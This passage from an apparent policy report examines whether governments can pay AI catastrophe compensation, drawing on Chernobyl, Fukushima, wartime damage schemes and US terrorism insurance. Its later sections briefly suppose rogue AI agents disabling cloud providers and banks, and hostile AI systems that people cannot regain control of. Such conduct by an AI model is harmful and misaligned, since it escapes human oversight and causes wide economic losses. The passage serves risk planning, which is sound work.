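Wrong-way risk is easier to see in Belarus. After the accident, Belarus lost the use of 264,000 hectares of farmland, including some of its best arable land, and 200,000 hectares of forest. The cost of helping the victims led to the heavy tax on wages. The accident thus increased what the government owed and shrank the economy it could tax. If Belarus had still been part of the Soviet Union, Moscow could have made up the difference with money from regions that the fallout never reached.

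### How Japan pays for Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant, and three reactors melted down. Japanese law makes the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable without limit and regardless of negligence. It does not make the state liable. In 2022, the Supreme Court found that the accident might well have happened even if regulators had acted, and lower courts have followed that ruling. In September 2026, a court ordered TEPCO to pay 103 evacuees and cleared the government, according to Jiji Press's *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026).

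The government paid anyway, because TEPCO could not otherwise have paid the claims against it. Before the accident, the government had committed to pay only a small amount. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) shows that the company received 188.9 billion yen under the indemnity law already in force, and about 60 times as much in grants under a scheme that parliament created in August 2011. The indemnity covered about 1.4 percent of the compensation TEPCO now expects to pay, close to the share of Hurricane Maria's cost in Dominica that the Caribbean risk pool covered.

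Under the 2011 scheme, the money reaches claimants in several steps:

1. The government gives special bonds to a state-backed body, the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation.
2. When claims fall due, the corporation cashes some of the bonds. The government borrows the money for this from private banks.
3. The corporation passes the cash to TEPCO as a grant, and TEPCO pays the claimants.
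4. TEPCO and other nuclear power companies pay yearly contributions to the corporation, which returns the money to the government. The government also hopes to recover some of its costs by selling the corporation's shares in TEPCO.

Kanamori and Kåberger observe in *Distributing the Costs of Nuclear Core Melts* that most of these payments never appear as government spending, because the scheme assumes the industry will repay them. Claimants got their money early, but the argument over who finally pays can go on for decades.

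By 31 July 2026, TEPCO had paid 11.74 trillion yen, according to its progress report *福島復興本社における賠償・環境再生・復興推進等に関する取り組み状況* (2026). That is about 2.3 percent of Japan's 2011 GDP of roughly 500 trillion yen, or an average of 0.15 percent a year. About a third went on decontamination and related work. TEPCO had agreed on about 94 percent of the other compensation it expects to owe. The grants continue, and TEPCO (2026) announced another on 25 November.

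In October 2011, TEPCO expected to pay 1.01 trillion yen in compensation. It has since raised that estimate on more than 20 occasions, to 13.76 trillion yen. A guarantee capped at the first estimate would have run out within about a year.

Compensation is only part of the cost. Enerdata's *Fukushima disaster related-costs soar to US$188bn (Japan)* reports that the industry ministry's estimate of the accident's total cost, including decommissioning, rose from 11 trillion yen in 2013 to 21.5 trillion in 2016. The 2016 estimate is about 4 percent of Japan's 2011 GDP. Ziegler's (2026) *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima* reports that Japan's Board of Audit warned in November 2026 that decommissioning could cost considerably more than planned.

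### What kept Japan able to pay

Fukushima Prefecture had about 2 million of Japan's 128 million people, and the rest of the country kept working and paying taxes. But the Reconstruction Agency (2025) notes that the disaster devastated many coastal municipalities whose finances were already weak. If those municipalities had guaranteed compensation, payments would have stopped almost at once.

Japan's ability to pay after Fukushima was partly luck. In late March 2011, Shunsuke Kondo, the chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, described a worst case to the prime minister in which people might have had to leave areas up to 250 kilometers from the plant. Those areas would have included Tokyo, whose metropolitan area produces about a third of Japan's output and contains its ministries, largest banks and bond market. A worse accident at the same plant could therefore have disabled all three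 parts of the state's capacity to pay: revenue, borrowing and administration.

Japan's tax system still worked normally after the earthquake and tsunami. To help fund rebuilding, parliament added a surcharge of 2.1 percent to income tax bills for 25 years from 2013, so someone who owed 100,000 yen paid 2,100 yen more. After Chernobyl, Belarus had taxed firms at 18 percent of their wage bills.

The government could also borrow at almost no interest. In 2013, the Board of Audit estimated that recovering 5 trillion yen of aid could take 31 years, with total interest of 79.4 billion yen, or 1.6 percent of the sum (*Taxpayers take note state may need 31 years to recoup ¥5 trillion*, The Japan Times, 2013). Rates have since risen. RNA News, citing a Board of Audit count, reported an unrecovered balance of roughly 8 trillion yen. At 2 percent a year, interest on that balance would cost 160 billion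 yen annually, about twice what the Board had estimated for the full 31 years.

Most claimants were also easy to identify and reach. About 1.48 million people were eligible for additional payments that began in 2023 under revised guidelines. By May 2026, TEPCO had paid or scheduled payments to about 1.37 million of them, according to its *中間指針第五次追補等を踏まえた追加賠償の対応状況* (2026). TEPCO advertised in newspapers and opened 41 temporary offices to find the others. By the end of July, a public mediation center had received 32,426 disputes and closed all but 740. Most of the closed cases ended in a full settlement.

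Getting the money back from the industry has been harder. The Board of Audit now expects the state to recover its funds in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, and 15 years later if TEPCO's share price stays where it is, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). The accident had wiped out most of the value of those shares. It also led to the shutdown of every other reactor in Japan for nearly two years from September 2013, so the other power companies owed contributions while their nuclear plants earned nothing. The industry pool that CSIS proposes for AI could have the same problem. If one model caused a disaster and regulators suspended others like it, the companies would lose income just when the pool needed refilling.

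### Why debt was a poor guide

Japan's public debt was over 200 percent of GDP in 2011, about twice Grenada's ratio when Hurricane Ivan struck. The Soviet government's debt was well under half of its annual output in 1986. Judged by debt alone, the Soviet Union would have seemed the most reliable of the three guarantors and Japan the least.

Japan borrowed in its own currency, mostly from its own savers, who trusted it to raise enough tax to repay them. The Soviet Union had almost no bond market, relied on oil exports for foreign currency, and covered much of its deficit by creating money. When oil revenue fell, it had few other ways to pay what it had promised.

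For both governments, the direct yearly cost of the accident was under 1 percent of national output. If only the size of the cost had mattered, the Soviet Union could have kept paying for decades. Its weakness before the accident mattered more than the size of the loss, which became decisive only when Belarus had to pay its share alone. Comparing two accidents can't fully separate these effects, partly because the Soviet Union and its successors promised benefits to about five times as many people as were eligible for Japan's additional payments. Even a financially healthy government might have reduced the number of people covered.

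The longer claims last, the more the guarantor's solvency matters, even if the disaster itself doesn't weaken it. Belarus was still spending money on Chernobyl in 2025, 39 years after the explosion. If a guarantor has a 0.5 percent chance of defaulting in any year, the chance that it defaults at least once in 40 years is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 percent. If an AI accident only interrupted business, the government might settle the claims in a few years, but people left with lifelong injuries would depend on its solvency for the rest of their lives.

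## War damage compensation in Britain and Germany after 1940

Germany promised to compensate property owners for war damage in a decree of 30 November 1940, and Britain did the same in an act of 26 March 1941. A lost war could both create the claims and destroy the state that had promised to pay them, whereas Chernobyl was at most one cause of the Soviet collapse.

The British state survived the war and eventually paid about £1.25 billion for damage to land and buildings. The German Reich fell in 1945, and West Germany, founded four years later, compensated owners under a new law that set its own terms.

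### Britain's compulsory contributions

Britain did not promise compensation for war damage in the First World War. Claim forms warned that the government could give "no guarantee" of it, as a minister reminded Parliament, according to the official record of debates (Hansard, 1925). By 1940 bombers could destroy whole districts, and private insurers had stopped covering war damage to buildings. The War Damage Act 1941 therefore made owners of land and buildings contribute towards compensation, whether or not a bomb had hit their property. For most buildings the yearly charge was a tenth of the rental value used for income tax, due each July from 1941 to 1945.

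A new War Damage Commission paid the claims, and the Treasury covered whatever the owners' contributions did not. The owners' share shrank, according to ministers' answers in Hansard (1943), Hansard (1946) and Hansard (1950) and the government's totals for 1961.

| Date | Contributions so far | Payments so far | Contributions as a share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1943 | about £75 million | just over £100 million | about 75% |
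| March 1945 | £152 million | £230 million | 66% |
| July 1950 | £198 million | £908 million | 22% |
| 1961 | about £200 million | about £1,250 million | 16% |

In 1945 the government had expected to pay about £750 million in all. The final bill was two thirds higher.

Separate insurance schemes covered movable goods. Businesses paid £77 million in premiums and received £93 million. Households paid £16 million and received £116 million, largely because each had some free cover, up to £350 for a married man with two children.

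### Cost of repair and loss of value

If a building was worth repairing, the Commission paid the reasonable cost of the work only after it was done, though it could pay for large projects in stages. If the building was a total loss, the Commission paid the fall in the property's value at March 1939 prices. West Bromwich History describes a landlord, Mr Bayliss, whose bombed houses the Commission valued at £125 each before the damage and £15 after it. It offered him £330, which matches three houses at £110 each. He complained to his member of Parliament, without success.

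Owners whose property was a total loss waited longest. In April 1946 a minister could not say when the value payments would begin. An order in 1947 raised them by 45 percent, or by 60 percent where planning rules prevented the owner from rebuilding, and the Commission added interest of 2.5 percent a year from the date of the damage. With the 45 percent increase and seven years' interest, the payment for a house lost in December 1940 and valued at £110 would have been about £187. Building costs had more than doubled since 1939, so this would not have been enough to replace the house.

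Owners of repairable houses did better. The Commission paid whatever the work cost when it was done, so the government bore the risk of rising prices. In 1950 the Chancellor, Stafford Cripps, told Parliament that he could not state the outstanding liability because it depended on what repairs would cost when owners carried them out.

People in Britain who lost their clothes and furniture could receive compensation before the war ended. IBCC Digital Archive's *War damage documents* (1942) record the case of Sarah Green of Salford, who lost her home on 22 December 1940. She received advances of £6 for clothing five days later, £23 for furniture and clothing in March, and £7 in August.

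### Why waiting made the British promise safer

By March 1945 the Commission had paid less than a fifth of its eventual total. Paying faster would not have rebuilt many more houses, because the armed forces had taken many of the building workers, and airfields and arms factories needed most of the others. H.M. Stationery Office's *Works and Buildings*, the official history of wartime construction, covers the shortages of labor and materials and the government's restrictions on private building.

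Suppose builders could repair 100,000 houses a year at £200 each, for a total of £20 million. If the government gave 300,000 owners £200 each at once, a total of £60 million, builders could still repair only 100,000 houses that year. The owners would bid against one another, and the price of a repair might rise toward £600. The government would then have spent three times as much for the same number of repairs. One of the act's purposes was to avoid that kind of inflation.

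Payments peaked at £220 million in the year to March 1948, roughly 2 percent of national output. By then soldiers had returned to the building trades, and American and Canadian loans had helped to pay for imports. The Commission's offices had kept working throughout. Hansard (1948) puts their cost since 1941 at £6.8 million, about 1.3 percent of the £508.5 million the Commission had paid for completed repairs.

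Deferring most of the compensation until after the war lowered wrong-way risk, because the war was both creating claims and using up the means to pay them. But deferral left owners more exposed to defeat than prompt repair would have. If Britain had lost, a claim payable in 1947 would probably have been worthless, whereas a house repaired in 1941 would have stayed repaired.

### What happened to claims on the Reich

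Germany began preparing for claims a week after it invaded Poland. A decree of 8 September 1939, reprinted in Helbig's *Der Luftschutz in Schulen und Hochschulen* (1942), set up a procedure for officially recording damage. Germany then promised compensation by decree in November 1940. Büchner and Hoffmann's *Kriegsschäden-Verordnungen* (1941) contains some 350 pages of rules and commentary for lawyers on that decree and a companion decree about personal injuries.

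The Reich paid some of these claims during the war. Some bombed-out families also received furniture that the state had stolen from deported Jews. But many owners still held unpaid claims in Reichsmarks when the Reich surrendered. In 1966 the Bundesfinanzhof, West Germany's highest tax court, was still ruling on how to set the Reich's wartime payments against an owner's losses.

The Reich had paid for much of the war by creating money, and by 1945 there was far too much of it for the goods on sale. In June 1948 the American, British and French occupation authorities replaced the Reichsmark with the Deutsche Mark. Ten old marks became one new mark or, for many savings, only 0.65 (Hauser 2010, *Zwei deutsche Lastenausgleiche*). An owner who had received 10,000 Reichsmarks in compensation in 1943, and had banked the money because no builder was available, could have ended up with 650 Deutsche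 Marks.

People the Reich had not yet paid for war damage got nothing from the currency conversion, while those who still had a house, farm or factory kept it. Hughes (1991), in *Lastenausgleich unter Sozialismusverdacht*, counts the unpaid claims among the monetary wealth that any effective reform had to destroy.

### A levy on half of what had survived

German politicians remembered the consequences of the hyperinflation of the 1920s, which had put much of the cost of the First World War on savers. Hughes argues that the failure to compensate these savers properly drove many of them to the Nazis. After 1945, with monetary wealth nearly gone, surviving real property seemed the only possible source of compensation.

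A 1946 American plan for currency reform included levies of 10 to 90 percent on wealth and wartime gains. Its drafters expected it to replace about 30 percent of most people's losses. General Lucius Clay, who ran the American occupation, supported the levies, but officials in Washington thought them socialist, and one feared they would set a precedent for the United States. The Allies eventually carried out the currency reform without the levies and left compensation to the Germans.

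A stopgap law of 1949 taxed wealth at up to 3 percent a year and gave the money to people in need. In August 1952, the Equalisation of Burdens Act (*Lastenausgleichsgesetz*) took 50 percent of the wealth that each person or company had held on 21 June 1948, the day after the old currency lapsed. The Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, describes this as a one-off levy on surviving wealth. The act gave small fortunes an allowance and charged owners less if they had suffered war damage. Property owners whose mortgages the currency reform had cut by nine tenths had to pay the difference to the compensation fund.

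The levy was much easier to pay than its rate suggests. Owners paid it in quarterly instalments until March 1979, according to *Übersicht über das Lastenausgleichsgesetz* (2023), a paper by the German parliament's research service. Someone with 60,000 marks of taxable wealth owed 30,000. Over 30 years, that comes to 1,000 marks a year before interest, or 1.7 percent of the original wealth. The tax court found that owners could normally pay the levy out of the income from their property. The government had fixed the instalments at 1948 and 1949 values, so inflation and fast growth made them even easier to pay.

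The main compensation for lost property favored small losses. Hauser gives the rates that applied in 1961:

| Recorded loss, in Reichsmarks | Share compensated | Basic payment, in Deutsche Marks |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 100% | 4,800 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 40% | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 25% | 25,000 |
| just over 1,000,000 | 6.5% | about 65,000 |

Recorded losses totaled 60.7 billion Reichsmarks, and Hauser puts the main compensation at 43.1 billion Deutsche Marks, or 71 percent. That percentage overstates how much of the loss was compensated, because the authorities recorded losses at 1935 tax values, which were usually low, and the compensation total adds together marks paid over half a century. In 1950, 10,000 marks would have bought 3,808 cubic meters of new building, compared with 573 in 1990. Unpaid claims earned 4 percent simple interest from 1953, which made up for part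 of the delay.

Like Britain, Germany met urgent needs first. It began paying a monthly allowance of 70 marks in 1949, but the main compensation began only in 1957, fourteen years after the firestorm in Hamburg. Pensions and other regular support became the largest part of the programme.

### Survivors paying other survivors

Bartels, a senior official in the agency that ran West Germany's compensation scheme, describes its principle in *Überblick über den Lastenausgleich* (2019): people whose property had survived the war should share the burden of those who had lost almost everything. About 18 million of the country's 50 million people had claims, half of them refugees and expellees from the east. The scheme never aimed to replace losses in full; parliament paid what it decided the country could afford.

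British contributions had also moved money from lucky owners to unlucky ones, but an owner paying in 1941 got some protection in return, because the next bomb might hit his own house. A West German paying in 1952 already knew that his house had survived and got nothing for his money, so the government had to be strong enough to make him pay.

The amount such a levy can raise depends on how much is left. Let *d* be the share of a country's wealth that the disaster destroys and *t* the rate of the levy on the rest. The share of losses that the survivors can make good is at most

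$$c = \frac{t\,(1-d)}{d}$$

with a ceiling of 1. At a rate of 50 percent, the levy could cover every loss until a third of all wealth had gone. If half had gone, it could cover half the losses, and if 90 percent had gone, under 6 percent. The formula leaves out later growth, which mattered a great deal in West Germany. By Bartels's count the special levies supplied only 53 billion of 145 billion marks. Most of the rest came from general taxes, which the recipients paid too.

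Compensation required both surviving wealth and a government willing to redistribute it. East Germans had held the same claims on the Reich as West Germans, but the East German state set up no comparable scheme. It offered refugees and expellees some redistributed land, and Hauser reports that only about 2 percent of them received any. Finland ran a smaller version of the West German scheme for some 450,000 people driven out of Karelia, and also divided land directly. The Finnish state had survived the war, so compensation can become redistribution even when the state that guaranteed it does not fall. In Germany, the Reich's fall meant that claimants had to wait for a successor state and accept its terms.

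West Germany also inherited working tax offices. Bartels explains that they could collect the levy and look up the prewar tax values of bombed houses. The compensation offices had to start from nothing, and at their peak there were about 600, with 25,000 staff. Many expellees had no documents, so the authorities accepted witness statements and had people from the same home region check them. Hardly anyone could prove what furniture they had lost, so the authorities paid one of three flat sums based on the family's prewar income or wealth.

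### AI disasters that damage institutions or buildings

After an AI-enabled attack that erased records but left homes and factories unharmed, *d* would be close to zero, and the survivors could easily afford to compensate the losers. The difficulty would be proving who had owned what. West Germany's tax records were on paper in many towns, so no single attack could have erased them all. A modern tax authority keeps much of the same information in linked databases. Witness statements and flat payments could make up for some of the lost records, but West Germany took years to process millions of claims that way. Offline copies of property and tax records might help claimants more than a higher limit on the guarantee.

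A levy on AI company shares would also be harder to collect than one on farms or apartment blocks, because the disaster could wipe out most of the shares' value, as the Fukushima accident did to TEPCO's.

The British method would suit an attack that destroyed power stations or factories but left the government working. The state could pay for food and temporary housing at once, promise to cover the cost of repairs, and release that money as equipment and workers became available. The method would suit a pandemic badly, because houses would still be standing and survivors would need nurses and medicines immediately.

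Both schemes also paid most of their money after the fighting had stopped. Britain could put off repairs because it expected its builders to come home. If hostile AI systems kept attacking the same networks, or people could not regain control of them, payment might never become easier. Like Grenada and Dominica, Britain and West Germany had help from a largely undamaged economy, in their case the United States. An AI disaster might also damage the economies that could otherwise help.

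If the government fell, holders of its guarantee would be in much the same position as Germans in 1945. Any successor would set its own compensation rules, probably under pressure from millions of people who needed homes and incomes. West Germany compensated the smallest losses in full and the largest at 6.5 percent. A company with a billion-dollar claim on the old state could reasonably expect no more than that lowest rate.

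## US terrorism insurance and the attack modelled above its limit

The United States has a standing scheme for terrorist attacks, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. It would collect the money for the government's share of losses after an attack, whereas Britain's wartime scheme collected money from property owners during the bombing. Congress created the program in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars and many insurers had begun to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Insurers must offer terrorism cover with most kinds of commercial property and liability policy. The government shares the largest losses, though no attack has yet triggered the program.

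### Who pays after an attack

The current terms appear in the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The Treasury secretary must first certify that someone committed a violent or dangerous act in order to coerce the American public or government. The payments then work as follows:

1. Each insurer pays its own claims up to a deductible, equal to 20 percent of its eligible premiums in the previous year.
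2. If the industry's insured losses for the year exceed $200 million, the government pays 80 percent of each insurer's losses above its deductible. The insurer pays the other 20 percent.
3. Payments stop once the year's insured losses reach $100 billion, counting both the insurers' share and the government's.
4. The Treasury recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on commercial policies, including those of customers who had declined terrorism cover.

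An insurer with $10 billion of eligible premiums and $5 billion of claims from an attack would pay the first $2 billion and a fifth of the remaining $3 billion, for a total of $2.6 billion. The government would pay the other $2.4 billion.

If insurers' payments fall short of an industry-wide threshold, $58.7 billion in 2026, the Treasury must recover 140 percent of the shortfall or, after a smaller attack, 140 percent of what it paid out. Any further recovery is at the secretary's discretion.

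The government's share would always be well below $100 billion. Insurers earned $327 billion in eligible premiums in 2025, so their deductibles add up to about $65 billion. If an attack cost $100 billion and used up every deductible, the government would pay about $28 billion. However, the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* predicts that federal payments would begin far below the combined deductibles, because an attack would hit some insurers much harder than others. If the affected insurers' deductibles totaled only $20 billion, the government would pay $64 billion. It would then have to recover about $32 billion, a tenth of a year's eligible premiums.

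The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection, so it has no fund to draw on. Its ability to recover the money through the surcharge also depends on businesses continuing to buy insurance. An attack that bankrupted many of them would leave fewer to pay the surcharge, much as the reactor shutdowns after Fukushima weakened the companies that owed contributions.

The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 in June to extend it (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). The Senate passed its own bill unanimously on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both bills would extend the programme to 2034, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences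 await resolution*). At the end of September, the two chambers still had to agree on one version.

Many AI disasters would fall outside the programme. It covers only acts intended to coerce, so it would exclude a disaster that a model caused by accident. The programme can cover cyberattacks, but Congress's auditor, the GAO, warns that an attack on computers may not meet the requirement that an act be violent or dangerous. In May 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, proposed to the Treasury a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber losses (FDD 2026).

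### The yearly data call

Every year the Treasury collects figures from insurers about their terrorism cover. In this *data call*, it also describes an imaginary attack and asks the larger insurers what the attack would cost them. All but the smallest companies have had to take part since 2017.

The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists seize a fully fueled cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up about 70 meters above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The explosion damages eleven data centers and an electricity substation. At the same moment, malware the group planted earlier disables a large cloud provider throughout the United States. A quarter of the provider's service returns after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three quarters after three days and all of it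 after a week.

Each insurer chooses whichever cloud provider would cost it the most. It then estimates the total and divides it among its customers' deductibles, its own share, private reinsurance and the government. Added together, the insurers' answers give these results:

| Type of insurer | Insured loss | Government's payment | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger US insurers | $4.2 billion | $1.1 billion | 26% |
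| Foreign specialty insurers | $5.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 27% |
| Captives | $4.7 billion | $2.2 billion | 48% |
| Total | $14.6 billion | $4.8 billion | 33% |

The explosion accounts for about $1.6 billion. Nearly all the rest comes from the cyberattack, mostly from income that businesses lose while their cloud services are down. The U.S. Treasury expects to recover its whole payment at the 140 percent rate, which would raise about $6.8 billion.

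*Captives* are insurers owned by the companies they insure. They tend to have little premium income and therefore small deductibles, so the government starts paying sooner. If an AI backstop copied this formula, a developer that insured itself through a captive could have less of its own money at stake than one that bought cover from a large insurer.

An attack not much stranger than this one could reach the programme's $100 billion limit. In 2024, US insurers had sold cyber cover with combined limits of $1.94 trillion. Some of that cover lies outside the programme, but claims equal to about 5 percent of the total would come to $100 billion.

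### Where the $240 billion figure comes from

Advocates of a data call for AI cite a modeled attack on a nuclear plant with losses above $240 billion. The figure comes from the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024). Treasury staff produced it with commercial software for modeling terrorism losses, not through a data call.

The model treats Indian Point, a closed nuclear plant 36 miles north of Midtown Manhattan, as still running. In one version, terrorists crash an airliner into a reactor but the safety systems survive, and property damage comes to $3.9 billion. In the other, armed attackers disable the safety systems, and 15 to 20 percent of the plant's radioactive material escapes over several days. The wind carries it 50 miles south. Damage to other people's property reaches $240.8 billion, about three times the inflation-adjusted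 worst cases in government studies from 1957 and 1975. The model also gives 391,740 injured workers but only 24 immediate deaths among them, because it assumes much of the population gets away.

Most of that loss might not count toward the programme's $100 billion limit. Many property policies exclude radioactive contamination, and the programme shares only losses that insurers cover. The clearly eligible claims are the plant's own insurance and about three quarters of the $5.1 billion in workers' compensation, roughly $7 billion in total. Insurers would have to cover nearly two fifths of the damage to other people's property before the total reached $100 billion. The U.S. Treasury's estimate of workers' compensation for this attack is far too small to push the total past the limit, although the Treasury suggests that such claims could do so in a worst case.

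Victims would instead depend mainly on the nuclear liability law, which provides about $16.1 billion from insurers and the industry. Congress would have to approve compensation for the other $225 billion.

If insurance covered the whole $240.8 billion loss from the modelled attack, claims would exceed the $100 billion limit by $140.8 billion. Insurers that had met their deductibles would owe nothing more, and the Treasury secretary would divide the available money among the claims. Policyholders would receive about 42 cents on the dollar unless Congress passed a new law.

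The government could afford to pay the rest. Federal revenue was about $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, so the entire loss would equal 4.6 percent of a year's revenue, or 17 days' worth, and the part above the limit would equal 10 days' worth. The government borrowed nearly $1.8 trillion that year without such a disaster. The loss would be about 0.8 percent of US national output, while Fukushima compensation has come to roughly three times that share of Japan's.

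The limit is a political decision about how much to promise, rather than a measure of what the state could pay. Congress set it at $100 billion in 2002, when that was 5.4 percent of federal revenue. Revenue has nearly tripled since then, which would have been a good reason to raise a limit based on ability to pay, but Congress has left the figure alone, and it is now 1.9 percent of revenue. Congress has mostly used later extensions to move more of the risk to insurers.

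### A data call for AI

In an August essay, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed that the US government run the same kind of exercise for AI catastrophes. Insurers have almost no past AI disasters to base estimates on, and were in a similar position with terrorism in 2001. Military planners and researchers already run war games about AI, but actuaries rarely then work out what the disaster would cost. A detailed scenario can also suggest precautions, even if the cost estimate is poor.

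The obvious objection is that an AI disaster could be worldwide, and that one failure could set off others until the losses were far beyond anything in the terrorism scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the worry is justified and give three reasons to try anyway:

- An AI-enabled cyberattack or biological attack would do many of the same kinds of damage that insurers already estimate for other disasters.
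- Nobody can tell whether the method works for AI without testing it. In the autumn of 2001, terrorism insurance looked like a lost cause, and the market has since recovered.
- Any policy for frontier AI will have to grow with the technology, and the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

The low cost is a good argument for an experiment. The comparison with terrorism is a weaker one, because the market recovered with the government covering most of the largest losses. No attack has been certified since 2002, so nobody has been able to check insurers' estimates against a real one. Estimating the cost of separate kinds of damage also helps less if they happen together. A cloud failure during a power cut, for example, may cost much more than the sum of the two.

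The formal model behind the proposal appears in Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*. It sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Scenario writers move events from the last group into the second, and underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly they are. In the simplest version, total losses up to time *t* are

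$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes so far and *Z*ᵢ is the loss from each. Catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate, in what mathematicians call a Poisson process. The average yearly loss is then the number of catastrophes expected in a year multiplied by their average cost.

An estimate of average yearly losses depends on which disasters the analyst can imagine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one kind of disaster has happened before and costs $10 billion once every 10 years, an average of $1 billion a year. A second kind has been imagined but has never happened. It would cost $500 billion once every 100 years, adding $5 billion a year. A third kind, which nobody has thought of, would cost $2 trillion once every 200 years, adding $10 billion a year. An analyst who counts only the kind that has happened before would estimate $1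 billion a year. Including the second kind raises the estimate to $6 billion, but the true average is $16 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions about the cost of the work, repeating the process gives better estimates than relying on history alone. They recommend keeping the scenario writers independent of the underwriters. They also expect the process to calm some fears, since underwriters can give a frightening but implausible scenario a very low probability.

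The simple formula assumes that each loss is independent of the other losses and of their number. That assumption would be false in the chain of disasters that critics worry about. The formula also leaves out the guarantor's finances.

### Adding federal revenue and borrowing

On the 2026 form, insurers report how much they would claim from the government. None of the form's questions about the attack concerns federal revenue or borrowing. In the scenario, the Treasury secretary certifies the attack quickly, which presumes that the government is still working normally.

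In the Ashburn attack, the Treasury could easily lose more in tax revenue than the $4.8 billion it would pay insurers. At 17 cents of federal tax per dollar of output, it would lose that much if the attack reduced national output by about $28 billion, which the United States produces in roughly eight hours. Businesses would make up some of the lost work later, but the tax lost from a week of cloud failures could still exceed the claims.

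The same question would change the Indian Point result. The New York metropolitan area produces about 8 percent of US output, so a year without its taxes would cost the federal government roughly $400 billion, well above the $240.8 billion of property damage. The radioactive plume could also reach Lower Manhattan, where the Federal Reserve Bank of New York helps the Treasury sell its debt. In a typical week the Treasury sells around half a trillion dollars of bills and bonds, mostly to repay old ones. If it could not hold those sales for a week, it would need about twice as much cash as the property loss.

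Two attacks could therefore lead to the same insurance claims but very different risks that the government fails to pay them. The current form would record the same claim for a port bombing that led investors to buy government bonds, as they did in 2008, and for malware that stopped bond trades from settling.

With estimates of both claims and *payout capacity*, the Treasury could calculate a rough *conditional default probability*. Let *p*ₛ be the yearly chance of scenario *s*, *L*ₛ the payment the government would owe, and *K*ₛ the amount it could actually pay in time. If no two scenarios happen in the same year, the chance of a failure to pay in full, given that one of them happens, is

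$$q=\frac{\sum_{s:\,K_s<L_s}p_s}{\sum_s p_s}$$

Suppose a port bombing has a 1 percent chance each year, and a cloud failure and an attack on bond settlement have a 0.5 percent chance each. If the government could pay after the first two but not the third, *q* would be 0.5 divided by the total of 2, or 25 percent. The accuracy of this figure would depend on the list of scenarios.

The Treasury's tax and debt offices, perhaps with help from the Federal Reserve, could supply the extra figures that insurers could not. They might have to give the results to Congress in private, because attackers could choose targets from a public list of attacks that would stop the government from borrowing.

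## A US guarantee tested against AI disasters of increasing size

The United States could pay far more than the terrorism programme's $100 billion limit. To see how much more, suppose Congress promised to cover all losses from an AI disaster. This leaves out the private layers beneath the backstop, but they total only a few tens of billions of dollars, which is small compared with the biggest losses.

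The federal government collected $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, or 17.3 percent of GDP, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025), which implies a GDP of about $30 trillion. Receipts were 3 percent higher in the first 11 months of fiscal 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), and the economy has grown too, so percentages based on 2025 are still close. The government ran a deficit of $2.0 trillion in those 11 months. The Congressional Budget Office projects federal debt of 101 percent of GDP at the end of fiscal 2026 and 120 percent ten years later, according to American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook*.

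### From $20 billion to a year's GDP

The events in this table are illustrations of scale, and any of them could cost much more or less than the amount shown.

| Loss | Share of GDP | Share of yearly federal revenue | AI event that might cost this much | Likely condition of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.07% | 0.4% | A faulty AI agent corrupts records at thousands of companies | Unharmed |
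| $200 billion | 0.7% | 4% | An AI-enabled attack cuts power to a large region for weeks | Sound, unless the attack also reaches payment systems |
| $1 trillion | 3.3% | 19% | Rogue agents disable a big cloud provider and several banks for a month | In recession, but able to borrow if its bond market works |
| $3 trillion | 10% | 58% | An engineered epidemic costs about a third as much as COVID-19 | Dependent on emergency borrowing |
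| $30 trillion | 100% | 580% | An engineered pandemic costs three times as much as COVID-19 | Able to pay a small fraction at best |

A $20 billion loss equals about a day and a half of federal revenue. At this size, private payers are weaker guarantors than the government. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends that policymakers require the major AI developers to insure catastrophic risks through a specialized insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly. Like the members of an industry pool, its owners could be poorest just when it needed more money from them. A state backstop could remove most of that wrong-way risk, because a loss this small would barely affect federal finances. But Trout lists the prospect of a government bailout among the things that make companies less careful.

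A loss of $200 billion equals two weeks of federal revenue. Paying $1 trillion in one year would raise the deficit to about $3 trillion, or 10 percent of GDP. The 2020 deficit was larger, at about 15 percent of GDP.

If losses equaled a year's GDP, the government would need almost six years of tax revenue at the pre-disaster level to pay claimants, even if it spent nothing on anything else. No foreign economy could give the United States as much help, relative to the size of the US economy, as Grenada and Dominica needed relative to theirs, and creating money would not supply the missing goods. The table does not cover human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or be paid.

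### A model of shrinking capacity

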